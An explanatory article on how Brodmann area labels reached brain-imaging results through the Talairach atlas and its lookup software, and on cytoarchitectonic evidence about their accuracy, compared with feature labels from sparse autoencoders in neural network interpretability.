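# Brodmann labels in brain atlases and feature labels in neural networks: what happens when labels go unchecked

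## What do a brain atlas label and a network feature label each claim?

A Brodmann area is a region of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, whose cells are layered in a distinctive pattern. The German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann published a numbered map of these regions in 1909, and researchers who scan living brains still use his numbers to report where they found activity. Feature labels are much newer. A feature label is a short description, such as "plural nouns", that a person or a language model attaches to one component of the activity inside an artificial neural network. These labels are used in interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs.

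For years, imaging researchers published Brodmann numbers that nobody had checked against brain tissue. Interpretability researchers now often publish feature labels after reading only a few examples. Do the problems with the Brodmann numbers predict the problems that feature labels will have?

### Folds, cells and Brodmann's map

The human cortex is too large to lie flat inside the skull, so it folds. Each groove is called a sulcus (plural sulci) and each ridge a gyrus (plural gyri). About two thirds of the cortical surface lies inside the sulci, according to a retrospective on the first 15 years of the journal *Brain Structure and Function*. Anatomists have named the larger folds, which recur from person to person and are easy to identify on an ordinary MRI scan.

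Cytoarchitecture is the arrangement of cell types and layers within the cortex. To see it, an anatomist has to cut a post-mortem brain into thin sections, stain the cells and look at them through a microscope. *A novel approach to cytoarchitectonics* dates meaningful research on the subject to the nineteenth-century introduction of the Nissl stain, which colours cell bodies. The basic pattern has six layers, numbered I to VI from the surface inwards. In *Regional variations in cell structure of the cerebral cortex*, Brodmann (1909) listed how one patch of cortex can differ from its neighbour. The cells may be more densely packed, larger or of a new type; one layer may thicken at the expense of the next; the whole cortex may become thinner; a layer may split into sublayers or disappear.

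The clearest case is at the central sulcus, a deep groove running down the side of the brain. The cortex in front of it, which Brodmann called area 4, lacks layer IV (a band of small, grain-like cells) and has giant pyramid-shaped cells in layer V. The strip directly behind it, which he called area 3, has layer IV but lacks the giant cells. Brodmann described this contrast to German psychiatrists at Jena in April 1903, according to the biography from the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS, 2020).

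Brodmann worked through the rest of the cortex in the same way and drew the result as a surface map in 1907. He reprinted it in 1909, remarking that he had nothing essential to add. The map shows the outer and inner sides of a hemisphere in two flat views. It has 43 areas, but the numbers run higher because Brodmann used one series for all the mammals he studied. He found area 49, for instance, in the rabbit and the hedgehog, but it is not on the human map. *Pioneers of modern brain research*, a history of Brodmann's Berlin colleagues Cécile and Oskar Vogt, compares the 43 areas with the roughly 200 that recent research suggests.

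A flat drawing of one typical brain cannot show the cortex buried in the sulci or how brains differ between people. Brodmann drew separate cross-sections to show that area 17, the main visual area, extends much further inside its sulcus than on the open surface. He called the front border of area 4 "purely subjective", something an anatomist could settle only by examining many brains. He also acknowledged that area 46 had no constant relation to particular sulci.

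Area 45 roughly matches a wedge of the inferior frontal gyrus, low on the side of the frontal lobe. Brodmann placed its borders near several named sulci but warned of "great individual variations" in those sulci. His contemporary Campbell drew no such area and grouped the whole inferior frontal gyrus with the cortex behind it. Brodmann thought Campbell had missed the distinct layer IV that sets the gyrus apart. Such disagreements persisted, and *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* notes considerable differences among the maps that anatomists published during the twentieth century.

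A scan of a living person shows the folds of the cortex but not its cell layers, mainly because the scan is too coarse. An MRI scanner records one value for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. In an ordinary anatomical scan, a voxel is about a millimetre across, while the entire cortex is only two to four millimetres thick. Brodmann's sections were 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick. *Organization, fine structure, and stereotaxic maps of the human Bed nucleus*, a study of a small structure deep in the brain, prefers stained sections to MRI for the same reason, because very narrow parts of the structure do not show up at the scanner's voxel size. MRI does give some information about tissue, since its signal varies with myelin, the fatty coating of nerve fibres, but Brodmann defined his areas by cell bodies. A researcher with a volunteer's scan can therefore see the inferior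 frontal gyrus but has to infer where area 45 is.

Researchers kept using the numbers anyway. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM) describes the map as "schematic" and also as a tool for localising data from functional MRI, scans that track signal changes while a volunteer performs a task.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

An artificial neural network computes with lists of numbers. A language model, for example, splits text into words and word fragments, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives. A position in such a list is called a neuron, by loose analogy with a brain cell, and its value for a given input is its network activation.

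A neuron is easy to name if it responds to a single thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. When a researcher raises or lowers that activation, the model's output moves towards or away from blue things. Many neurons don't fit this ideal, and the same neuron may respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

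*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered the explanation that a network may hold more features than it has neurons if it stores each feature as a direction (a particular mixture of many neurons) and lets the directions overlap a little. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one neuron. One feature sets the neuron to +1 and the other sets it to −1. A reader of that neuron can tell which feature is present unless both occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, they cancel in only one out of ten thousand, so the network stores an additional feature with few errors.

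Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition occurs in large models. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other will both show up in both neurons if their directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Whether or not it occurs, a single neuron is a poor unit to label, so researchers have looked for directions instead. In this field, "feature" usually means such a direction, treated as one unit of meaning.

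The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to models such as Pythia-70M, a small language model. A researcher first picks one place in the model and records the list of activations there, h, over a large body of text. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the SAE then computes

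- a code, z = f(h);
- a reconstruction, ĥ = b + Dz;
- and, during training, a loss to make as small as possible, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z), averaged over the recorded activations.

The columns of D are the feature directions, and b is a fixed offset. Each entry of the code z is one feature's activation. z usually has several times as many entries as h, but most are zero on any one input. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where Ω(z) is often the sum of the absolute values in z and λ sets the penalty's weight.

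Suppose a layer has two neurons and the text has three properties worth recording: a plural noun, French, and a date. Shi and colleagues analyse an arrangement of three directions 120 degrees apart. In this example, the directions are (1, 0) for plural nouns, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for dates. The first neuron changes with all three properties, so no single name fits it. Suppose also that an SAE has these three directions as its dictionary, with b = 0 and λ = 0.1. For each direction, its encoder f multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of the direction, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

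| Properties in the text | h | Code z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Plural noun, strength 2; French, strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| All three, strength 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is present, the code recovers it exactly. When a plural noun occurs in French text, the plural-noun entry is too low and the French entry is wrongly zero. When all three properties are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is the same as for text with none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The method depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together.

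The penalty steers training towards these three directions. A dictionary of four arrows along the neuron axes (up, down, left and right) could also rebuild every h without error, but French text of strength 1 would need two entries, 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of about 0.14. The slanted dictionary needs one entry, for a penalty of 0.10. The penalty also shrinks the entries. In the first row of the table, an encoder free to choose its output would do best to output 1.95 instead of 2, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the tiny error. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this shrinkage is a general property of penalties on absolute values.

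Training a feature dictionary rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse codes, and the loss has no term for concepts such as plural nouns. Training produces a list of directions, each identified only by its position in the dictionary, and for large models the list can run to millions. A person or a language model names the directions afterwards.

### The three parts of a label

To assign either kind of label, a researcher observes something and uses a rule to choose a name. By using that name, the researcher claims that the brain region or network feature has a property they may not have observed.

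When a researcher writes "this peak lies in BA 45" (Brodmann area 45), the peak is the point where a brain activation, a change in scanner signal linked to a task, was strongest. To label it, the researcher aligns the volunteers' scans to a standard brain, reads off the peak's coordinates, and looks up the number printed there in an atlas. For many years this was the atlas that Talairach and Tournoux published in 1988. The researcher is making a cytoarchitectonic claim, which is that the cortex at that point has the cell layers Brodmann described for area 45. Nobody checks this, because the volunteers are alive and checking would mean cutting and staining their cortex.

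A label can be wrong even when the observation behind it is sound. A real and repeatable peak labelled "BA 45" might sit in neighbouring area 44 in most of the people scanned. Readers also tend to infer a function from the number. Areas 44 and 45 have long been associated with speech, so readers easily take "BA 45" to mean "a language region". That is an additional claim, and even a correct number does not establish it. *Pioneers of modern brain research* gives area 19, in the visual cortex, as an example of a Brodmann area that is not a meaningful functional unit.

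For the label "this feature represents plural nouns", the observation is a set of network activations. Suppose the feature activated most strongly on the words "dogs", "houses" and "taxes". The rule is that a person or a language model reads these top-activating examples and writes down what they have in common. But other descriptions, such as "words ending in s", also fit these three words. To choose between the two descriptions, a researcher could try "children", a plural noun that doesn't end in s, and "runs" used as a verb, which ends in s but isn't a plural noun. Testing a label against evidence that wasn't used to write it is validation. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature description a hypothesis and rate the evidence for it as weak when it consists only of selected activating examples.

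The meaning of the "plural nouns" label is less clear than that of BA 45, because "represents" has several senses. A modest claim is that the feature is active on plural nouns and inactive elsewhere. A stronger one is that the model uses the feature to mark plurality, for instance to write "the dogs are" and not "the dogs is". Barez and colleagues include both in their definition, which requires a feature's activation to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. Shi and colleagues separate the two, along with four other levels of claim, since the network need not use a feature that someone has described well in words. An anatomist could, at least in principle, settle whether a point lies in area 45 by staining the tissue. The right test for "plural nouns" depends on which claim the writer intends. A claim about when the feature is active can be tested on fresh text, while a claim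 about use has to be tested by changing the feature inside the running model.

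## How did Brodmann numbers get onto the Talairach atlas and into published results?

Talairach and Tournoux made their 1988 atlas from a post-mortem brain, which they sliced and photographed. They took the Brodmann numbers from a drawing rather than examining the brain's cells, although an anatomist could have stained the cortex and put it under a microscope. Other people later copied those numbers into lookup software, and from there into the results tables of scanning studies.

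### One brain and three axes

A researcher needs a fixed reference point to say where something is in a brain. Talairach and Tournoux used two small structures deep in the brain, the anterior commissure (AC) and the posterior commissure (PC), because these vary little from person to person. Brett, Johnsrude and Owen (2002) describe the procedure in *The problem of functional localization in the human brain*. The researcher turns the brain until the gap between the hemispheres is vertical and the line from AC to PC is horizontal. The AC is the origin, (0, 0, 0), and x runs from left to right, y from back to front and z from bottom to top, all in millimetres. A point at (−50, −20, −30) is 50 mm to the left of the AC, 20 mm behind it and 30 mm below it.

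Brains differ in size, so the same coordinates in two people may not fall on the same structure. The atlas therefore came with a scaling method, the proportional grid, which stretches or shrinks different parts of a brain by different amounts. One factor scales the distance from the AC to the PC to match the atlas. Others scale the distances from the AC to the top, bottom and sides of the brain, and from the PC to the back. The top of the atlas brain is 73 mm above the AC, according to the MRC CBU Imaging Wiki's *The MNI brain and the Talairach atlas*, a guide from a brain research unit in Cambridge. If the top of a volunteer's brain is 80 mm above the AC, a point 40 mm up moves to 40 × 73/80, or 36.5 mm. The grid gives two brains roughly the same size and outline but does not line up their individual folds.

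The atlas brain belonged to a 60-year-old French woman. Talairach and Tournoux sliced it parallel to the gap between the hemispheres and photographed the slices. They then drew the corresponding horizontal and frontal sections from the photographs, as Brett, Christoff and colleagues explain in a conference poster, *Using the Talairach Atlas with the MNI template*. The atlas shows only one hemisphere in detail, so users had to assume the other was its mirror image. In the foreword, Talairach and Tournoux called their method "valid with precision only for the brain under consideration". *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*, a systematic review, quotes this line and suggests that it may not be widely known among the atlas's users.

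### Numbers placed by eye

Talairach and Tournoux added the Brodmann numbers by comparing the folds of the brain in their atlas with Brodmann's published map and writing each number where they judged the matching place to be. They marked no borders between areas.

Talairach and Tournoux acknowledged in the atlas that their labels could be uncertain. Brett, Johnsrude and Owen quote the warning: "The brain presented here was not subjected to histological studies" (histology is the study of tissue under a microscope), and the transfer of Brodmann's map "sometimes possesses uncertainties". In the same sentence, Talairach and Tournoux note that the map is usually a two-dimensional picture, which leaves out the cortex inside the sulci, the grooves in the brain's surface. An atlas made of slices shows that cortex too, so they must have extended numbers from the nearest visible ridge into the grooves.

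A reader who found "20" on a plate could not tell how confident Talairach and Tournoux had been in that label or how far area 20 extended. For a point halfway between a "20" and a "21", the reader had to choose a number.

### From printed plates to lookup software

Researchers could look up a coordinate by hand, by finding the right plate and reading off the closest number. Later they could also enter three coordinates into the Talairach Daemon, an online database, and get back a label.

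To build the database, its makers had to label every cubic millimetre of the atlas brain, which meant drawing the borders that Talairach and Tournoux had left out. The makers' page *Talairach Coordinate Space* acknowledges that the atlas has no explicit boundaries between Brodmann areas and contains several inconsistencies. The makers traced each area, expanded it into a three-dimensional volume and placed the borders using rules that they justified mainly with Brodmann's 1909 book. The borders were therefore a second inference built on the first, again made without stained tissue from the atlas brain.

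Talairach Client, a program for querying the database, shows none of this in its output. According to the *Users' Manual for Talairach Client 2.4.3*, each label has five levels: hemisphere, lobe, gyrus, tissue type and cell type. One sample label is "Left Cerebrum, Temporal Lobe, Inferior Temporal Gyrus, Gray Matter, Brodmann area 20". The Brodmann number is at the "cell type" level, although nobody had looked at this brain's cells.

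The cortex is so thin that coordinates often miss it. According to the manual, in an experiment designed to activate the mouth area of the motor cortex, only 38% of the sites fell inside any Brodmann area. Searching a cube 3 mm wide around each site raised the share that received a Brodmann number to 62%. Widening the cube to 5 mm raised it to 92%, and to 7 mm, 100%.

A wider search is more likely to find a Brodmann number, but it may find several. The manual describes a 5 mm cube around (45, 45, 15), in the right frontal lobe. Of its 125 cubic millimetres, 84 are white matter, 21 are area 46, 16 are area 10 and 4 have no tissue label. The program's nearest-grey-matter search enlarges the cube until it contains grey matter, then returns the most frequent label. If the first cube with grey matter were like this one, the user would see area 46 but not that area 10 was nearly as frequent.

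Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, measured how much depends on such searching. They transferred the atlas's finest level of labels, which includes the Brodmann numbers, to a different standard brain. These labels covered only 26.5% of the grey matter in the left hemisphere, compared with 76.7% for the atlas's gyrus labels. Filling the gaps with the labels of neighbouring points raised coverage from 26.5% to about 79%, so about two thirds of the labelled grey matter got its label from neighbouring points.

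The Daemon's makers tested it in *Automated Talairach atlas labels for functional brain mapping* (Lancaster, Woldorff and colleagues, 2000) by comparing its labels with those that researchers had given their own coordinates in more than 250 published studies. Averaged over all locations, at least 70% of the labels matched. When the search extended 5 mm in each direction, more than 90% matched at most sites. With a grey-matter search, the Daemon matched the published labels 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a group of experts who had labelled some of the same coordinates by hand from the atlas.

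These results are good evidence that the labels were consistent, but weak evidence that they were correct. Researchers usually took their Brodmann numbers from the Talairach brain, so the comparison mostly shows that the software assigned numbers from the atlas much as people did. Where Talairach and Tournoux had put a number in the wrong place, the Daemon, the experts and the original authors could all give the same wrong label.

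By 2005, nearly all neuroimaging reports used Brodmann numbers to specify the cortical areas they studied, according to Uylings, Rajkowska and colleagues (2005) in *Consequences of large interindividual variability for human brain atlases*. Software spread the numbers further. *Evolution of Human Brain Atlases* names two tools, BrainMap and the Brain Atlas for Functional Imaging, with digital Brodmann areas derived from the 1988 atlas. Users could see the areas on screen in the second tool but not in BrainMap.

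A table in *Detection of Alzheimer’s disease by displacement field and machine learning* lists brain regions whose volume had changed, with labels from the Daemon. The row for the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, gives Brodmann areas 18, 19, 20 and 37. The other columns give the number of voxels and an earlier study that reported the region, but no column shows how reliable the Brodmann numbers are.

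### Three sources of error and a second standard brain

Brett, Johnsrude and Owen separate three reasons why a Brodmann number read from Talairach coordinates may be wrong:

- The number may be wrong on the atlas brain itself, because Talairach and Tournoux estimated it.
- The volunteer's brain may be out of line with the atlas, so that a coordinate points to one place in the volunteer and another in the atlas.
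- People differ in where their areas lie and how large they are, so a number that is right for the atlas brain may be wrong for the volunteer even when the two brains are well aligned.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Better alignment software helps only with the second. Scanning more volunteers may average out some of the misalignment, but it cannot help with the first, because every study reads its numbers from the same plates. Ten laboratories could find the same peak, look it up and publish the same wrong number. An atlas of a single brain cannot solve the third problem, however carefully an anatomist stains that brain. For a group of people, the label should be a probability, and anatomists later worked out such probabilities from sets of stained brains.

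The second source of error grew when researchers changed the brain they aligned their scans to. Researchers at the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) wanted a standard more representative than one woman's brain, so they averaged MRI scans of hundreds of healthy people. They first scaled 241 brains to the Talairach brain by hand, using landmarks, and averaged them. They then automatically aligned 305 scans to that average and averaged those. The template that became standard, ICBM152, is the average of 152 scans aligned to the 305-scan average.

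The MNI brain never matched the atlas exactly. The MRC CBU Imaging Wiki suggests that the atlas brain has a rather odd shape that stretching and rotating cannot reproduce. The MNI brain is about 5 mm taller and 5 mm longer, and its temporal lobes reach about 10 mm lower. The point (32, −4, −50) is in the temporal lobe of the MNI brain but below the lowest slice in the Talairach atlas, which is at z = −40. The point (−8, −76, −8) is well inside the visual cortex at the back of the MNI brain, but in the atlas it is in the fluid around the brain.

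SPM, a widely used analysis package, aligned scans to the MNI brain but called the results "Talairach coordinates", which made the difference between the two brains easy to miss. Its developers meant that the axes followed Talairach's convention. Many users then looked up the coordinates directly in the Talairach atlas to find a Brodmann number, since in 2002 there was still no published estimate of Brodmann areas for the MNI template.

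Researchers could convert the coordinates first. Lancaster, Tordesillas-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2007), in *Bias between MNI and talairach coordinates analyzed using the ICBM-152 brain template*, aligned 100 brains both ways and found average differences of 5 to 13 mm. Their own conversion reduced these to 1 to 2 mm. mni2tal, an earlier and popular formula, reduced the differences low in the brain, where the temporal lobes are, but increased them at the front, back and top.

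### A temporal-lobe peak from scanner to table

Suppose a group of volunteers name pictures in a scanner, and the analysis finds a brain activation low in the left temporal lobe.

1. **Aligning the scans.** The software fits each volunteer's brain to the MNI template. Most programs blur the images before fitting them, according to the MRC CBU Imaging Wiki's *BrodmannAreas*, and the blurring removes much of the detail of the folds. The same coordinate may therefore fall on a ridge in one volunteer and in the neighbouring groove in another. This is the misalignment error.
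2. **Choosing the peak.** The researcher reports the peak's coordinates, say (−50, −20, −34). The activation itself may cover several structures, and the peak's position has a statistical error that researchers rarely quantify.
3. **Converting to Talairach coordinates.** With mni2tal, the point becomes (−49.5, −20.8, −27.6), more than 6 mm higher. An older formula on the same wiki gives (−44.8, −22.7, −31.4). The two answers are about 6 mm apart, almost as far as the first formula moved the point. A researcher who skips this step looks up the original coordinates and may read the wrong part of the atlas. All of this adds to the misalignment.
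4. **Looking up the number.** Suppose the Daemon returns "Inferior Temporal Gyrus" and "Brodmann area 20". The 20 is where Talairach and Tournoux judged it to be by eye, and the border with the next area is where the Daemon's makers put it. If the point missed the grey matter, the number came from a few millimetres away. This is the error in the atlas itself.
5. **Applying it to the volunteers.** The researcher prints "left inferior temporal gyrus, BA 20" beside the coordinates. Even if the number is right for the atlas brain, that point may lie in another area in some of the volunteers. This is the error from individual differences.

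The coordinates, the gyrus and the Brodmann number appear in the same table row, although the evidence for them differs greatly. The researcher can check the gyrus on the volunteers' own anatomical scans, but can't check the Brodmann number that way.

### Why researchers wanted the numbers, and the case against the atlas

Researchers converted coordinates to Brodmann areas partly to compare human results with those from other animals. Much of what anatomists know about connections between cortical areas comes from monkeys, because tracing connections in people is extremely difficult. Human coordinates can't locate the matching place in a monkey's brain, but a human area defined by its cell layers may have a counterpart in monkeys with the same Brodmann number. A researcher who could call a peak "area 45" could look up what was known about area 45 in monkeys. *BrodmannAreas* gives such comparisons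 as the main reason for the conversion.

The numbers also gave researchers a shared vocabulary. The makers of the Daemon argued that coordinates, though precise, could not connect scanning studies with work that had never used them. Brett, Johnsrude and Owen add that differences in cell layers often accompany differences in function, and that researchers could compare their results with more than a century of earlier data. With the atlas, a researcher with no training in anatomy could use this earlier work by looking up three coordinates.

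These advantages depend on the number being right. If it is wrong, the researcher assumes the connections of the wrong monkey area and compares the result with the wrong studies. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, the atlas was at first a provisional solution and soon proved not precise enough.

Devlin and Poldrack, in *In praise of tedious anatomy* (2007), called the atlas an "alluringly easy but bad option" for locating brain activations. They had four objections:

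1. It shows the brain of one 60-year-old woman, which represents neither the population nor any other individual.
2. Almost all major software aligns scans to MNI templates, so users have to convert their coordinates. The conversion adds error, and researchers had not agreed on how to do it.
3. It shows one hemisphere, reflected to stand for the other, although the two sides of the brain are known to differ.
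4. Its authors transferred the Brodmann numbers by hand and were themselves uncertain about the result, so the labels look far more precise than they are.

The first three objections apply to any label read from the atlas, including the name of a gyrus. Only the fourth is specific to Brodmann numbers, and it is the hardest to repair. A better conversion formula largely answers the second, but even a perfect one would only lead the researcher to the right place in the atlas, where the Brodmann number is still Talairach and Tournoux's estimate. Devlin and Poldrack called these labels "guesstimates" and made the same complaint about the Daemon, because it takes its labels from the atlas.

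Devlin and Poldrack also pointed out that a Brodmann number can be too coarse to be useful. Faces, objects and written words all activate area 37, but in at least three distinct parts of it, so a reader who sees only "BA 37" in three papers may wrongly conclude that the three tasks use the same piece of cortex. They advised researchers to describe activations by the folds visible in their own volunteers' scans. They thought it best to leave out the Brodmann number where no map based on stained tissue covered the region.

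## How far from the tissue were labels placed by sulcal landmarks?

A researcher who distrusted the Talairach atlas could instead match the folds in their own scans to those in Brodmann's drawing and copy the number printed there. *Cortical Folding Patterns and Predicting Cytoarchitecture* (Fischl, Rajendran and colleagues, 2008) describes this method as even more common than starting from coordinates. The method avoids the errors of coordinate conversion, but it still assumes that the cell layers change where the folds do. Talairach and Tournoux made the same assumption when they placed their numbers by eye. Anatomists tested this assumption by staining post-mortem brains and comparing the borders between areas with the sulci.

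### Finding a border by measuring cell density

Anatomists in Jülich and Düsseldorf now find borders with a method that leaves less to personal judgement than Brodmann's did. Bruno, Lothmann and colleagues (2024), in *New organizational principles and 3D cytoarchitectonic maps of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, applied it to ten brains as follows:

1. They cut each brain into 6,000 to 7,500 sections, each 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick. They stained every fifteenth section for cell bodies and analysed sections 0.6 to 1.2 mm apart.
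2. They divided the image of the cortex into tiny squares and estimated how much of each square was filled by cell bodies. This measure is the grey level index.
3. They drew lines across the cortex, from just below its surface down to the white matter, and read the index along each line. The resulting curve, or profile, rises where cells are dense and falls where they are sparse. They rescaled all profiles to the same length so that they could compare thick cortex with thin.
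4. They summarised the shape of each profile in ten numbers, such as its mean and its spread.
5. They moved along the cortex, comparing each block of 12 to 30 profiles with the block next to it. A border appears as a peak in the difference between neighbouring blocks.

The difference they calculated is the Mahalanobis distance, D. If x and y are the average lists of ten numbers for the two blocks, and S is a matrix recording how those numbers vary from profile to profile, then

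D² = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y).

With only one number per profile, D is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose cell bodies fill 20% of the cortex in one block and 23% in the next. If profiles usually vary by 1 percentage point, D is 3, which suggests a real change. If they usually vary by 3 points, D is only 1. The full formula also avoids counting the same change twice when two of the ten numbers tend to rise and fall together.

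Bruno and colleagues accepted a peak as a border only if it passed a strict significance test, stayed in the same place when they changed the block size, and recurred in at least three adjacent sections. A person still has to use some judgement to trace the inner and outer edges of the cortex and check each border by eye. But another laboratory can repeat the calculation, and it does not depend on where the sulci are.

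### Areas 44 and 45

Brodmann's drawing places area 44 on the opercular part of the inferior frontal gyrus and area 45 on the neighbouring triangular part. The two areas together make up Broca's region. A short groove separates the two parts, so a researcher working from the folds would put the border between the areas at the bottom of that groove.

In *Broca's region revisited* (1999), Katrin Amunts and colleagues checked this in ten stained brains. According to Devlin and Poldrack's summary, the border was in one wall of the groove or the other, not at the bottom, and the sulci did not predict exactly where. The volume of area 44 also differed about tenfold between people. The same spot in the groove could therefore belong to area 44 in one volunteer and area 45 in the next.

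The folds were a much more reliable guide on the crests, where the opercular part was consistently area 44 and the triangular part was consistently area 45. A researcher could safely use the folds to label a brain activation on either crest, but only about a third of the cortex is exposed on crests.

### Areas 9 and 46

Further forward, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, Brodmann drew areas 9 and 46, which differ in degree. Layer IV takes up about 9% of the cortex's thickness in area 46 and about 6% in area 9, and its neurons are roughly a fifth more densely packed in area 46.

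Rajkowska and Goldman-Rakic mapped both areas in stained left hemispheres in 1995. According to Fischl and colleagues, the pair analysed how the areas varied across seven hemispheres and reconstructed the outer side of five. They found that the frontal sulci varied considerably. When they laid their maps over the Talairach atlas, they also found that a brain activation published as being in area 9 could have been in area 45 or 46.

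Anatomists disagree about how these areas are arranged. Bruno, Bludau and colleagues (2022), in *Cytoarchitecture, intersubject variability, and 3D mapping of four new areas*, compared the older maps. Area 46 borders area 45 in Brodmann's map, but two later maps show it surrounded by area 9. Rajkowska and Goldman-Rakic added transitional areas that share features of areas 9 and 46. The folds do little to settle the disagreement, because one of the grooves in the region, the middle frontal sulcus, is present in only about 86% of brains.

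Bruno and colleagues identified four new areas in this territory in 2022, and five more in 2024. All nine are in regions that correspond to parts of Brodmann's 9 and 46. One of the later five is SFG4, short for "superior frontal gyrus 4". The 2024 study examined both hemispheres of ten brains, and the area's main location was

- on the superior frontal gyrus in 8 of the 20 hemispheres;
- on the next gyrus down, the middle frontal gyrus, in 6;
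- deep in the sulcus between them in 4.

So in at least half the hemispheres, most of SFG4 lay outside the gyrus it is named after. A researcher who used that gyrus to locate SFG4 would often have been looking at a different area.

### How much of the error comes from poor alignment?

The problem extends beyond the frontal lobe. Amunts, Malikovic and colleagues (2000), in *Brodmann's Areas 17 and 18 Brought into Stereotaxic Space*, mapped the first two visual areas in ten stained brains because the Talairach atlas gave only their approximate positions. Devlin and Poldrack cite this work as evidence that even these areas vary a good deal between people. The 2005 review *Consequences of large interindividual variability for human brain atlases* also reported that the positions of visual and prefrontal areas still differed considerably after researchers had corrected for the size and shape of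 the brain.

*Cytoarchitectural maps of the human brain in standard anatomical space* concludes that borders between cortical areas miss the bottoms of sulci so often that the mismatch "invalidates correlations between gross morphology and microstructure".

Correcting for overall size and shape does not line up individual folds, so an area could keep a steady position relative to the folds around it and still appear to move when a researcher compares coordinates. To test whether areas also move relative to the folds, Fischl and colleagues used ten stained brains and eight areas, although three of the areas were available in only eight brains. Their software mapped each cortical surface onto a sphere and shifted it until its folds matched those of the other brains as closely as possible, without using any information about cells. They then transferred each person's area borders to every other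 person's brain and measured the average distance to the borders found there by staining.

The median error was about 2.7 mm for area 17 and averaged about 3.7 mm across the primary motor and sensory areas studied. For areas 44 and 45, it was about 7 mm in the left hemisphere and 9 mm in the right. Functional scans typically resolve detail of several millimetres, so an error of 2.7 mm makes little practical difference. An error of 7 to 9 mm can easily put a brain activation in the wrong area.

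Fischl and colleagues also compared their results with maps that anatomists had made using three-dimensional alignment, which doesn't use the surface folds in the same way. The surface method produced over seven times as many locations where an area overlapped in every brain. Much of the apparent scatter therefore came from poor alignment, and the folds are a better guide than earlier studies had suggested. The remaining scatter in areas 44 and 45 is harder to remove. Fischl and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the folds vary more in the frontal lobe and that these areas have more varied connections than the primary areas do.

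This is also a best case for labelling by landmarks, because Fischl and colleagues used a computer to match folds across the whole cortex. A researcher working from Brodmann's drawing matches a few folds by eye.

### Landmarks that work

The folds are most useful for locating the primary areas, which handle movement or receive input from the senses. The primary motor cortex lies along the central sulcus, and a bulge in the wall of that sulcus, the "hand knob", marks the part that controls the hand. The primary visual cortex, area 17, follows its sulcus closely. It also contains a band of myelin that some MRI scans can detect, so it is one of the few areas researchers can check in a living volunteer. The primary auditory cortex is associated with Heschl's gyrus, a ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. Everyone has at least one, although Devlin and Poldrack note that the number and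 size vary.

Researchers sometimes add V5, a visual area that responds to motion, to this list. Fischl and colleagues disagree, saying its position does not appear stable relative to the surrounding folds. They did not measure V5 themselves, so the question remains open.

Smaller folds may also be useful landmarks. In *Sulcal pleating captures functional boundaries in human visual cortex*, Williams, Hoyos and colleagues (2026) studied four small ridges in and around a sulcus towards the back of the brain, three of which are usually hidden inside it. The team scanned 33 adults as they watched patterns sweep across a screen, and used the responses to draw the borders between several visual maps. Each border crossed its expected ridge in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the border and the hemisphere. In a second group of 42 children and adults, the ridges predicted the positions of the maps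 about as well as an atlas built from many people's functional scans.

Devlin and Poldrack wrote that no systematic relation exists between folds and cell borders inside the sulci. The newer result from Williams and colleagues makes that claim look too broad but does not refute it, because they measured functional borders in living people and estimated the cell borders from an atlas instead of staining the same brains.

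### Atlas coordinates against function in mice

Human studies rarely test both the tissue and the function of an area in the same brain. In mice, researchers can at least find each animal's functional areas and compare them with an atlas. The mouse cortex is smooth and has no folds to use as landmarks, so researchers usually target an area by its distance from bregma, a point on the skull where bones meet.

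Narayanan, Tsukano and colleagues (2022), in *Biological constraints on stereotaxic targeting of functionally-defined cortical areas*, tested this practice in 41 mice. They marked reference points on each skull, played tones of three pitches, and used the pattern of cortical responses to locate the primary auditory area (A1), the secondary area (A2) and two other areas. They then compared these locations with a standard atlas based on stained tissue from 26 mice. Researchers treat the atlas's area Au1 as primary auditory cortex and its area AuV as a stand-in for A2.

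| What Narayanan and colleagues measured | Average share |
|---|---|
| Part of A1 that lay inside atlas area Au1 | 48% |
| Part of A2 that lay inside atlas area AuV | 54% |
| Part of atlas area Au1 that was A1 | 28% |
| Part of atlas area Au1 that was in any primary area | 44% |
| Part of atlas area AuV that was A2 | 10% |

A researcher who recorded from A1 and looked up the position in the atlas would have labelled it correctly about half the time. One who injected a substance at a random point in AuV, hoping to reach A2, would have succeeded about one time in ten. Accuracy was low partly because the atlas areas are larger than the functional ones, but it stayed low when Narayanan and colleagues used a looser threshold that made the functional areas bigger.

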